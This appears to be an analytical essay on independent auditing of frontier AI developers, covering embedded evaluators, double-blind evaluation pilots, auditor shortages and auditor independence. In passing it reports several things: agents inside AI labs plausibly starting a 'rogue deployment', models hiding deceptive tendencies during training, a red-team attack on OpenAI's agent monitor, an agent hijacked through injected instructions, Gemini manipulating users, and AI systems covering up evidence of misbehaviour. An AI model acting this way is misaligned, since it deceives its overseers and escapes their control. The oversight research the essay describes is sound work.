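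The next assessment exposed problems with working inside a company. After the Hugging Face attack, people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. According to MINT, the scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

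*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes rules that would prevent much of this. Under these rules, the developer would give evaluators any information they request or a specific reason for refusing. Both sides would agree on terms in advance, and the assessment would run continuously so that evaluators already know the systems when something goes wrong.

People at the research institute GovAI, the think tank Pour Demain, Harvard and Stanford wrote the paper. None is listed as belonging to METR or Redwood, which had done the work. This is the best evidence for the third premise in AI so far, because outsiders wrote specific rules by studying what had gone wrong for others. The evidence is limited, since no evaluator has yet shown that the full set of rules works.

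In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, on a small trial of a way to test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, so the result was worthless as a safety test. But the trial identified the security features organisations would want before trusting the method with real secrets, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

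Some of what auditors learn never appears in their results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined their own audits of whether five safety benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They found that the way an auditor implements the checks can produce a conclusion by itself, and that readers can't see those implementation details in the reported numbers. None of their results counted as confirmed under six quality checks. The study covered only two models, but a standard-setter who read only the original numbers would have missed the problem. The six checks also show that auditors can write down some of this knowledge once they have made the mistakes.

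Judgement is harder to write into a standard. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that an outside auditor of an AI agent can often only attack it or test its parts separately, then decide from the combined results whether it is probably safe. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, said she helps define what "good" means in every engagement. Both want shared standards, and Chowdhury wants them to state what an evaluation must achieve without prescribing the test.

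Auditing practice also changes within months. In July 2026 Apollo argued that testing finished models would not be enough, because a tendency to deceive could appear partway through training and then become hidden. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, with access to unfinished versions of models and relevant training data.

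The agreement addresses a problem that arises only when evaluators talk to staff. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Someone drafting a standard in January would have had little reason to think about such confirmations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the arrangement still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

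Standards writers who have too little contact with audits may produce checklists that nobody uses. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on auditing AI as part of larger systems and found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, and more than half of the documents did not specify who the auditor was. The review attributes this partly to the field's youth, which is fair, but more proposals won't show which of the existing ones work.

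### AVERI's pilot with Google

AVERI's pilot, reported in August 2026, built on the British institute's trial. Testing a company's model over the internet exposes the evaluator's secret questions to the company, and companies almost never hand over the model instead. AVERI and Google used OpenMined's software to keep the questions secret without Google handing over its model. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, on AILuminate prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

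The tests ran in a secure enclave, where the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a key it creates itself, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks the fingerprint and approves the code before sending anything. Google then supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the prompts, and only the evaluator receives the answers.

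Both sides may also have code they want to hide. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can accept code it can't read.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Running the model entirely on open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted some proprietary code that it could not inspect. Google's services also signed and verified the report meant to show that the enclave can be trusted, and outsiders could not rebuild one part of the software to check it. Writing for Google DeepMind, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. That is probably true, but AVERI still had to trust Google on some points that the technology should have let it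 verify.

AVERI could hardly have learned this from documents. A rule that evaluators must inspect all the code would have ruled out the pilot, though it looks reasonable on paper. Most of the cost came from legal agreements and code review, which an outsider might not expect. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing, according to earlier measurements of the chip. AVERI could now write template agreements and review procedures to save the next evaluator time. Its director of standards, Patricia Paskov, is one of the technical report's 30 authors, so the lessons should reach the people who write its standards.

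The pilot taught AVERI much less about judging a company. It covered one model and one set of prompts, and did not require AVERI to decide whether a developer's argument for safety held up. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no score, so it never had to defend an unwelcome finding in public. Outsiders received no assurance about the model, so the pilot was an evaluation, not an audit as Brundage and colleagues define it. Half of the technical report's authors are affiliated with Google, which is normal for a joint engineering project but would be unacceptable in an audit.

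### Borrowing experience from auditors

Standard-setters can use pilots to improve their methods without going into business as auditors. NIST did this with its ARIA programme. Its pilot, reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), assessed AI applications by annotating conversations and giving testers questionnaires.

A pilot is most useful to a standard-setter if it can reveal that the standard is unclear. The trial in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* would test for this by having at least two auditors rate the same topics, with a target of 90% agreement. AVERI's pilot did not make this comparison. However, the target could be met by chance, since two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). The measure that McGregor and colleagues used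 for BenchRisk avoids this problem.

Practising evaluators can also draft the standard themselves, as METR's staff and others did with AEF-1. They know what goes wrong in evaluations, but they are writing rules for their own work. AEF-1 sets no minimum level of quality for that work. Evaluators have good reasons to want freedom over their methods, but like any profession, they would also rather not be graded. A drafting partner that sells no evaluations, such as AVERI, could press them on whether to set a minimum.

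Some organisations have tried to both develop evaluation methods and run the evaluations. RAND (2024), an American research institute, announced about $38 million for Project Canary, a collaboration with METR. The two would test each new generation of frontier systems before release and share their methods and tools, partly to help new organisations start. This keeps the people who build the tools close to the evaluations, but it costs far more than AVERI set out to raise.

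It would be cheaper for AVERI to second a member of staff to an audit team for a few months to see how auditors decide that they have enough evidence. The auditor alone would remain responsible for the conclusion. Confidentiality would be the main difficulty. To protect their secrets, developers may restrict what evaluators take off the premises and require a cooling-off period before evaluators move to certain other work. A secondee who planned to write a public standard would probably face the same restrictions, and could bring back procedures but not always the cases that show why they matter.

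### Euro NCAP

The European New Car Assessment Programme, or Euro NCAP, is an older body that writes test protocols and awards star ratings for safety, while approved laboratories in several countries crash the cars. Governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers support it, and it has published ratings since 1997.

Euro NCAP's protocols leave test laboratories little to decide. In the frontal test it used for many years, the car had to hit the barrier at 64 km/h, give or take 1 km/h, with 40% of its width overlapping the barrier. The crash dummies had to be between 19 and 22°C, because temperature changes how they respond. When laboratories could interpret a protocol differently, Euro NCAP issues a technical bulletin to clarify it.

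Euro NCAP also uses manufacturers' own data, but checks a sample of it. To rate how badly a car would injure a pedestrian's head, it has the manufacturer predict the result at each point on a grid over the front of the car. A laboratory then tests a random sample of those points. If the sample scores 8 where the manufacturer predicted 10, Euro NCAP multiplies the manufacturer's whole predicted score by 0.8. An AI auditor could do something similar with a developer's safety tests, by rerunning some and marking down the rest if the reruns came out worse. Choosing a fair sample would be harder, because AI tests differ from one another much more than points on a bonnet do.

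Euro NCAP shows that strangers can apply a standard consistently if it is precise enough, but not that people without testing experience can write one. Some of its members, including the German motoring club ADAC and the British insurers' research centre Thatcham Research, run crash laboratories whose staff help to draft the protocols. In this respect Euro NCAP resembles the AI Evaluator Forum more than AVERI. It also has more time to refine its rules, since cars change more slowly than AI systems.

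### Which rules need an auditor's experience

A body can write much of a standard without doing audits. Lawyers, accountants and people who rely on audits can write rules about who may pay an auditor, what a report must disclose and when a developer may remove text from it. They may do this better than auditors, who have a reason to write lenient rules for themselves. The same is largely true of pass marks, which AI still lacks. An auditor can say whether anyone could measure a proposed limit, but has no special claim to choose it.

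Auditing experience matters most for the rules on evidence, which cover what access a question requires, how large a sample to take, how long the work needs and how to recognise a failed test. METR and Redwood learned at OpenAI that six days with limited access were too few, and AVERI learned from working with Google that it could not insist on inspecting all the code. But experience doesn't guarantee precise rules. Practising evaluators helped write AEF-1, which still specifies only "sufficient" access.

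Standards writers can also learn from other people's audits, as the proposed rules for embedded assessments show, but only if auditors publish their difficulties, and often they can't. Anthropic must approve what some of its evaluators publish, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, and AVERI's own report to Google is private. An organisation that audits keeps the unpublished lessons its staff have learned, but a body like AVERI may never hear of them.

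AVERI is therefore well placed to write rules on independence, reporting and secure access. It needs practising auditors as co-authors for the rules on evidence, because one test of a small model is too little experience for writing a standard on how to judge a whole company.

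## Whether there are enough auditors

The fourth premise is that enough competent auditors will come forward to apply the standards as demand for audits grows. By the end of 2026, the largest teams that evaluators had announced placing inside frontier developers had six people each, while the leading developers employed thousands.

### Who could do the work

METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy team. CNBC (2026) put the total at fewer than 50 full-time employees in October. METR's income has grown much faster than its staff. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024.

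That money also has to pay for research on what AI agents can do and for investigations of incidents, so not all of METR's small staff is available for audits. But a small team can cover several developers if the subject is narrow. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a project that studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

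Apollo Research does much besides audits. According to its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluating current models had become its second priority, behind research on whether future models will scheme against their developers. Apollo also builds software that monitors coding agents, and it has a governance team. Its San Francisco office had three people in May and aimed for more than ten by the end of the year.

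OpenAI's other assessors are similarly specialised. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to auditing.

Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its growth shows how quickly an evaluator can hire with investors' backing. But people who can measure a model's skill at such tasks may not be able to judge a developer's security.

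Governments also employ people who can test models. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Both it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The European Commission's AI Office has a mandate to enforce safety standards but lacks the capacity to do so, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Founders Pledge has paid two AI safety non-profits to help, giving $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force.

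Large professional firms could add the most people. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with the work led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. KPMG, Schellman and BSI have also taken on AI assessments. These firms know how to plan an audit, keep records and sign a conclusion, but probably few of their staff have helped train a frontier model.

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's claim that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 work specifically on safety. The safety figure looks too low, since METR and the British institute alone would account for most of it. Even if it were several times higher, few people would be available for audits, because most safety researchers do other work.

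### An estimate of demand

A rough estimate can start from Apollo's engagement at OpenAI, with six people working for four months, or 24 person-months. It covers only whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. Calculating a yearly total for the industry takes three more numbers.

- **Developers:** six, the number of companies whose executives signed the White House document in September.
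- **Risk areas:** four, the categories that Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover.
- **Audits a year:** two in each risk area, the upper end of their range for slow-changing matters.

The total is 24 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 1,152 person-months, or 96 people doing nothing but audits for a year.

The two teams of known size would supply eight of the estimated 96 person-years. METR's six researchers would provide six if they stay at Anthropic for a full year, and Apollo's team would provide two. Faculty, Transluce, Goodfire and METR's separate work at OpenAI would narrow the gap, but they would have to supply 88 person-years to close it.

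All four inputs are uncertain. The table changes one at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Auditors needed, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work per audit | Two people for three weeks | Six people for four months | Six people for six months | 6 to 144 |
| Developers | 4 | 6 | 12 | 64 to 192 |
| Risk areas | 2 | 4 | 7 | 48 to 168 |
| Audits a year in each area | 1 | 2 | 4 | 48 to 192 |

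The low figure for developers is four, the number METR covered in one project, and the high figure is the number of published frontier safety policies METR has compared. Two risk areas would cover most of what outside reviewers with internal access examine now. Counting seven would mean splitting misuse into biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks.

The amount of work per audit changes the answer by a factor of about 26, while each of the other assumptions changes it by a factor of three or four. The low value comes from an exercise in October 2026, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. If every audit took that little work, METR could do them all with its present staff. The high value amounts to a permanent team of six for each risk area at each developer.

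In three weeks, auditors can find flaws in one monitoring system, but they can't establish that a company has nothing worse elsewhere. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that even METR's team at Anthropic is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. They will receive as much material as employees do, and will spend most of their time keeping up with it. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Krell points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His firm does security consulting, so he has some commercial interest in larger audits, but METR and Redwood had the same trouble keeping up with their evidence at OpenAI in August.

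The central estimate may be too high, because auditors who return to the same company already know its systems. If the second audit of each year took half as long as the first, the total would fall from 96 to 72 people. The estimate may also be too low, because Apollo's subject is only part of one risk area and auditors cannot spend all year on audits. If they spent half their time on training, research and building tests, the industry would need 192 people. Demand will also come in bursts, because developers want results just before a release.

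These figures are too imprecise for planning. The estimate ranges from one person, with every assumption at its low value, to about 1,000, with every assumption at its high value. But any version in which auditors verify evidence themselves, instead of reviewing what a company gives them, needs far more people than evaluators had announced by the end of 2026.

The same arithmetic suggests that money is not the main obstacle. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) advertised a salary of $285,548 to $503,116. At the middle of that range, salaries for 96 auditors would total about $38 million a year, not counting computing, offices and support staff. METR alone raised commitments of nearly twice that in six months, though it has other uses for the money.

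### Why supply grows slowly

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in August that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the funds, but could not find the people, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). The summary said METR had 35 staff and warned that developers might have to slow their releases if too few researchers could evaluate new models.

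Audits are hard to staff partly because they require a wide range of skills. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because a team can't audit a job that none of its members knows how to do. That may be too strict, since financial auditors examine oil companies without knowing how to drill a well, and hire geologists when they need them. But AI auditors may have more trouble hiring the experts they need, because most people who have trained frontier models work for the developers.

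Evaluators also recruit from one another. METR now lists Ryan Greenblatt, who became known for his work at Redwood Research, among its technical staff. Such a move may put someone in a more useful job, but it doesn't increase the number of people in the field.

Salary is a smaller problem than it used to be, at least at METR, which says its base salaries are competitive with those at top AI labs. But developers also pay in shares, which a non-profit cannot offer and which can be worth far more than a salary. Developers can also buy evaluators. Zvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that accepted such an offer could no longer audit its new owner independently.

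Legal risk may put off the firms that could otherwise grow fastest. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors usually have much less money than developers or insurers, so a single lawsuit could ruin them. A developer might sue over an honest report that drove down its share price, or accident victims might sue an auditor who had found no problem. At the rough price of an AAL-1 audit, a firm would accept potentially enormous liability for a small fee. A sensible firm would refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need it.

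For some subjects, auditors also need permission to see the material. American law classifies much of what governments know about nuclear weapons design, so an auditor without a security clearance cannot see the information needed to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. Clearances usually require American citizenship and can take many months. Apollo offers to sponsor visas for its San Francisco recruits, which helps with the general shortage of auditors but not with the shortage of auditors who have clearances. Government institutes are better placed to do this work, and CAISI already tests OpenAI's models on chemical, biological and other national security risks.

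Auditors who do not need a clearance still have to protect developers' secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest background checks and dividing the most sensitive information among different auditors. The checks slow hiring, and dividing the information requires more people. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

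Evaluators can't use all the capacity they have, for reasons that hiring more people would not fix. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and can send only a limited number of requests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a harder hacking test based on unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy those flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments push up prices.

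### Ways to enlarge the supply

The most immediate remedy Brundage and colleagues propose is to combine organisations that each have some of the necessary skills. A large professional firm could subcontract specialists in biology or hacking, or several bodies could form a consortium under a lead auditor. This would draw on existing professionals, such as the security testers whom ordinary companies hire to break into their systems.

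CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's software for carrying out tasks on a computer, shows the value of combining conventional security skills with AI skills. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI's team found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. The team combined them with a trick that hijacks an AI agent's instructions, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer systems the agent could reach. Specialists in only one of the two fields might well have missed it.

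In a mixed team, each member can assume that another has checked a difficult point, and Brundage and colleagues warn that responsibility can become so diluted that nobody answers for the result. In the first phase at OpenAI, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each have a separate subject, mostly to do with whether models behave as intended. To turn this work into an audit of OpenAI, one organisation would have to cover the remaining risks and sign for the whole. Few organisations have experience of both frontier AI and large audits, so lead auditors may be scarcer than specialists.

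Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme to increase the number of qualified auditors over time. The basic tier would cover knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and holders could add endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or alignment. People without accreditation could still work on audits in limited roles, for example as technical analysts, and learn on the job. Firms could earn accreditation through their qualified staff and quality-control systems, and governments could require it when they buy AI.

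This resembles how accountants and doctors train, with juniors working under people who sign off their work. But examiners need agreed answers, and frontier AI auditing has no detailed criteria yet, so accreditation might show only that someone knows the vocabulary. Strict requirements introduced too early would also exclude some of the few people who can do the work now, including researchers who have investigated developers without any audit qualification. It would be safer to start with a record of supervised audits and add examinations once the criteria are settled.

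The largest untapped pool of auditors may be in universities, where many graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors already have the technical skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving them extra training and paid audit work. Even a small outside group can lead a developer to improve its model. FAR.AI's tests found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused when asked directly. After FAR.AI reported this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and reduced how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

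However, that success required no access to Google's internal records, whereas an audit requires access to the developer's. Academics build careers by publishing, but much of what an auditor learns must stay secret. An academic who gave one day a week would provide a fifth of a person-year, so meeting the central estimate this way would take 480 people. Graduate students are likely to receive job offers from the companies they have just audited, and a long cooling-off period before they could accept would deter many of them from auditing. Academics would be most useful for well-defined tasks, such as repeating a developer's tests, under a full-time lead.

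A legal safe harbour would remove a deterrent to auditing, but it would not train new auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour one that protects auditors and researchers who test in good faith under published rules, disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse confidential information. It would protect them from lawsuits and from retaliation, such as a developer closing a researcher's account. Developers could promise most of this in their own terms before any law required it, as many companies already do for people who report security flaws.

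A safe harbour of this kind would help independent researchers more than embedded teams, whose contracts already allow them to test. A large firm is more likely to worry that people harmed after a favourable report will sue it. Protecting it from those claims is riskier, because the possibility of a lawsuit is one reason auditors are careful. Brundage and colleagues therefore warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm that an audit should have prevented. A cap on damages that does not apply to reckless auditors might attract firms without removing the incentive to be careful.

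AI could reduce the number of auditors needed by reading documents, rerunning tests and watching for changes in a system. METR already offers free software for running tests of AI agents at scale. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent said AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. If auditors gained that much, the central estimate would fall from 96 people to between 48 and 69. METR doubts the size of the effect because respondents were judging their own work.

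The best direct evidence is less encouraging, because the AI agents that analysed the Hugging Face records for METR and Redwood were often unreliable. An auditor may also have to use a model made by the company under audit, or by a rival with a stake in the result. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and an AI assistant that trusted altered records would reach the wrong answer, however fast it worked. Chiodo mainly demands access to people, and a model cannot easily detect when an engineer is avoiding a question. AI should save time on repetitive checks, where a person can verify a sample, but auditors will need some of that time to supervise it.

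None of these remedies is likely to produce a hundred auditors in a year. Mixed teams could help soonest, because they use existing professionals, while accreditation and training would take several years to make much difference.

### Europe's shortage of medical-device auditors

In the European Union, a law on medical devices has already created demand for audits faster than auditors appeared. Before a company can sell a pacemaker or a hip implant there, a private organisation called a notified body must certify the device. National authorities designate these bodies, and manufacturers pay them.

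In 2010 French inspectors discovered that Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the company's quality system. The EU responded with a stricter regulation, adopted in 2017, that required better clinical evidence and outside review of more products. It also made every notified body apply again for the right to certify devices, under tougher requirements for expertise and independence.

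Demand for certification therefore rose while the number of notified bodies fell. More than 50 had worked under the old rules, but only about 20 had qualified under the new ones when the regulation took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Certification typically took more than a year. Nearly 23,000 certificates from the old system were due to expire by May 2024, about 17,000 of them in the last five months.

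Manufacturers warned that they would withdraw products, and children's heart specialists feared losing devices made in small numbers. In March 2023 the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, if they had applied in time. The number of notified bodies rose to 36 by early 2023 and later to around 50. Some devices will still be on sale under the old system's certificates more than a decade after the regulation passed.

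The notified bodies were only partly to blame. They complained that manufacturers applied late and sent incomplete files, partly because guidance on the new evidence requirements arrived slowly. Better guidance would have let the same staff issue more certificates.

AI has some advantages over medical devices. A dozen frontier developers could need many audits, but far fewer than 23,000 certificates, and finding one or two hundred specialists is easier than re-examining an entire industry's products. There are also no older auditors to disqualify. But AI has no older certificates to extend, so if the law requires an audit before release and no auditor is free, a developer must wait or the government must waive the rule. People who want AI development to slow down would accept the wait, but a government worried about foreign competition would probably choose the waiver.

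State laws such as Illinois's SB 315 are starting to create demand for audits. Europe's experience suggests that such laws should begin with the few riskiest developers and a modest level of assurance, then raise the requirements as auditors qualify. A later deadline alone would not help much, because audit firms hire when they expect paying clients. A fixed schedule of rising requirements would give them a reason to start hiring early.

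### What a standard-setter can do about the shortage

AVERI cannot pay auditors' salaries at any scale, protect them from lawsuits or grant security clearances. It also competes for the same people, since its planned staff of 14 would need much of the same expertise as auditors.

AVERI has more influence over the most important assumption, which is how much work each audit takes. Its pilot with Google could yield templates, and it could also write standard forms for evidence. These would let developers prepare complete files, which many European device manufacturers fail to do. If such measures cut the work per audit from 24 person-months to 16, the central estimate would fall from 96 people to 64. This would be a real saving only if auditors cut paperwork rather than checks.

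A good standard can also specify which tasks a junior may do, which need a specialist and which the lead auditor must do personally. Firms could then use scarce experts only where their expertise matters. The standard can set priorities, so that an auditor with three weeks instead of four months knows what to examine first, and require the auditor to tell readers what was left out. Without such rules, a shortage of auditors will make audits shallower, and readers may not notice.

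Standard-setters could also count auditors, which nobody has yet done thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues want public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists, how fast it is growing and how good the work is. Politicians could use the figures to decide when to tighten a requirement. AVERI would be well placed to write these reports because it sells no audits and gains nothing from exaggerating the shortage or the supply.

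Some good rules would make the shortage worse. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. This rule would probably exclude Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic chose and one of the few with a large workforce, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025.

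## Whether auditors stay independent of the companies they audit

Accenture assesses Anthropic and also runs a business group with it, so a harsh assessment could cost Accenture much more than the assessment fee. The fifth premise is that auditors will stay independent despite ties like this. An auditor may depend on a developer for money, access or both. Access is the harder problem in frontier AI, because an evaluator that refuses all payment still needs the developer to grant it access.

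### How a finding becomes softer

An auditor can go easy on a client without lying. Suppose it finds that a developer's software for monitoring its AI agents misses some kinds of misbehaviour, and the developer replies that a newer version fixes the problem. The auditor can call the gap "a serious weakness" or "an area for improvement", and could defend either phrase. It can spend the last week of the audit testing the newer version or take the developer's word for it. If its contract is up for renewal, it has a reason to choose the more lenient option each time, and its staff may sincerely believe that each choice was reasonable.

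Auditors can have financial reasons to favour a company besides the fees it pays them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that some skilled assessors may come from AI companies and still hold shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope for a job at the company they are assessing. They add that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour.

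METR avoids the most obvious of these ties by accepting no payment for its evaluations, but it still needs access to the models. A list of its evaluations published with METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has 15 entries from March 2023 to September 2026, and METR worked in partnership with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so METR can publish whatever it likes about DeepSeek's models and still examine the next one. OpenAI or Anthropic could deny METR access to their models by not inviting it back.

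Outsiders will find the pressure on evaluators to protect their access harder to detect than a fee. A developer that stops inviting an evaluator can blame security or a lack of staff time. Under disclosure rules such as those in AEF-1, readers learn how much access an evaluator had, but not what it left out to get more.

### Enron's auditor and the credit-rating agencies

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen staff had permanent offices in Enron's Houston headquarters, and several of Enron's finance managers had previously worked for Andersen. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and decided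 to keep it.

At about the same time, Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist in accounting rules, was objecting to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Andersen's clients left, and the firm collapsed within a year.

Andersen's audit of Enron had gone wrong long before its staff shredded documents. Removing Bass, one of Andersen's experts, didn't require anyone to falsify a figure, because Enron only had to influence which experts would judge its accounting. In 2002 Congress banned auditors of listed companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and gave the hiring of auditors to a committee of the board, but companies still pay their own auditors.

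Credit-rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay, failed in a different way. Investors paid for ratings until the 1970s, but after that the big agencies mostly charged the companies and banks selling the debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and asked the agencies to rate them. According to Scholl, if an agency's analyst thought a security did not deserve the top rating, the bank would take it to a more compliant competitor. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it.

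Andersen was afraid of losing one very large client. The rating agencies were competing for the same banks, so an agency that became strict would have lost business without making the market's ratings more accurate. Competition can therefore make auditors less independent, which is a concern for anyone who wants many new audit firms to enter AI.

### Scholl's critique and Fathom's answer

In a July 2026 article, Scholl applies this history to Fathom's plan for licensed private verifiers. Developers would choose their verifiers, so each verifier would have a reason to check only the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and price. In his view, any verifier that did more would be making a bad business decision.

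He expects customers to be a weak restraint. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down, but some buyers of AI might prefer a verifier that demands little, because they would get new features sooner and other people would bear much of the risk. He also doubts that punishment would be quick or severe enough. The rating agencies were punished for their mistakes only years later, and never enough to threaten their survival. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000.

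Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, agrees about the danger. He told CNBC in October that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom's plan aims to prevent this by threatening evaluators with the loss of their licences. Scholl counters that the government certified the rating agencies too.

The dispute is about whether anyone would discover a bad certificate in time. A wrong credit rating comes to light when borrowers stop paying, but a certificate that wrongly declared an AI system safe might go unchallenged for years, because the kind of accident it should have prevented might be rare. The threat of losing a licence would be much more convincing if the government regularly repeated some of the verifiers' work instead of waiting for disasters.

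Scholl also considers assigning verifiers at random so that developers can't shop for a lenient one, but objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. Economists have tested random assignment in another industry, along with a way of rewarding good work that doesn't depend on pleasing the client.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

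The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their smoke and waste water and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose its auditor and pay it directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system, and the rest carried on as before.

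In the new system:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- the auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, not from the factory;
- technicians revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors whose figures matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. Repeat measurements showed that the true share was 59%. Many of the false figures were just under the limit, where they would attract no attention.

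Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the difference came mainly from the incentives rather than the honesty of particular firms.

Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator could order them to close. Gujarat later began assigning auditors at random.

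The experiment has an important limitation even as evidence about pollution. Factories in the new system got all the changes together, so the results cannot show whether random assignment, the central fund or the repeat measurements had the largest effect. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get much less benefit.

### What carries over to AI

The most relevant result for AI is that, in Gujarat, firms that worked in both systems reported truthfully or not depending on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked. This suggests that auditors' sincerity is not enough to rely on. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo employ people who took up the work because they worry about AI, and they may well be more scrupulous than pollution auditors, but large firms entering a growing market will resemble the pollution auditors more closely.

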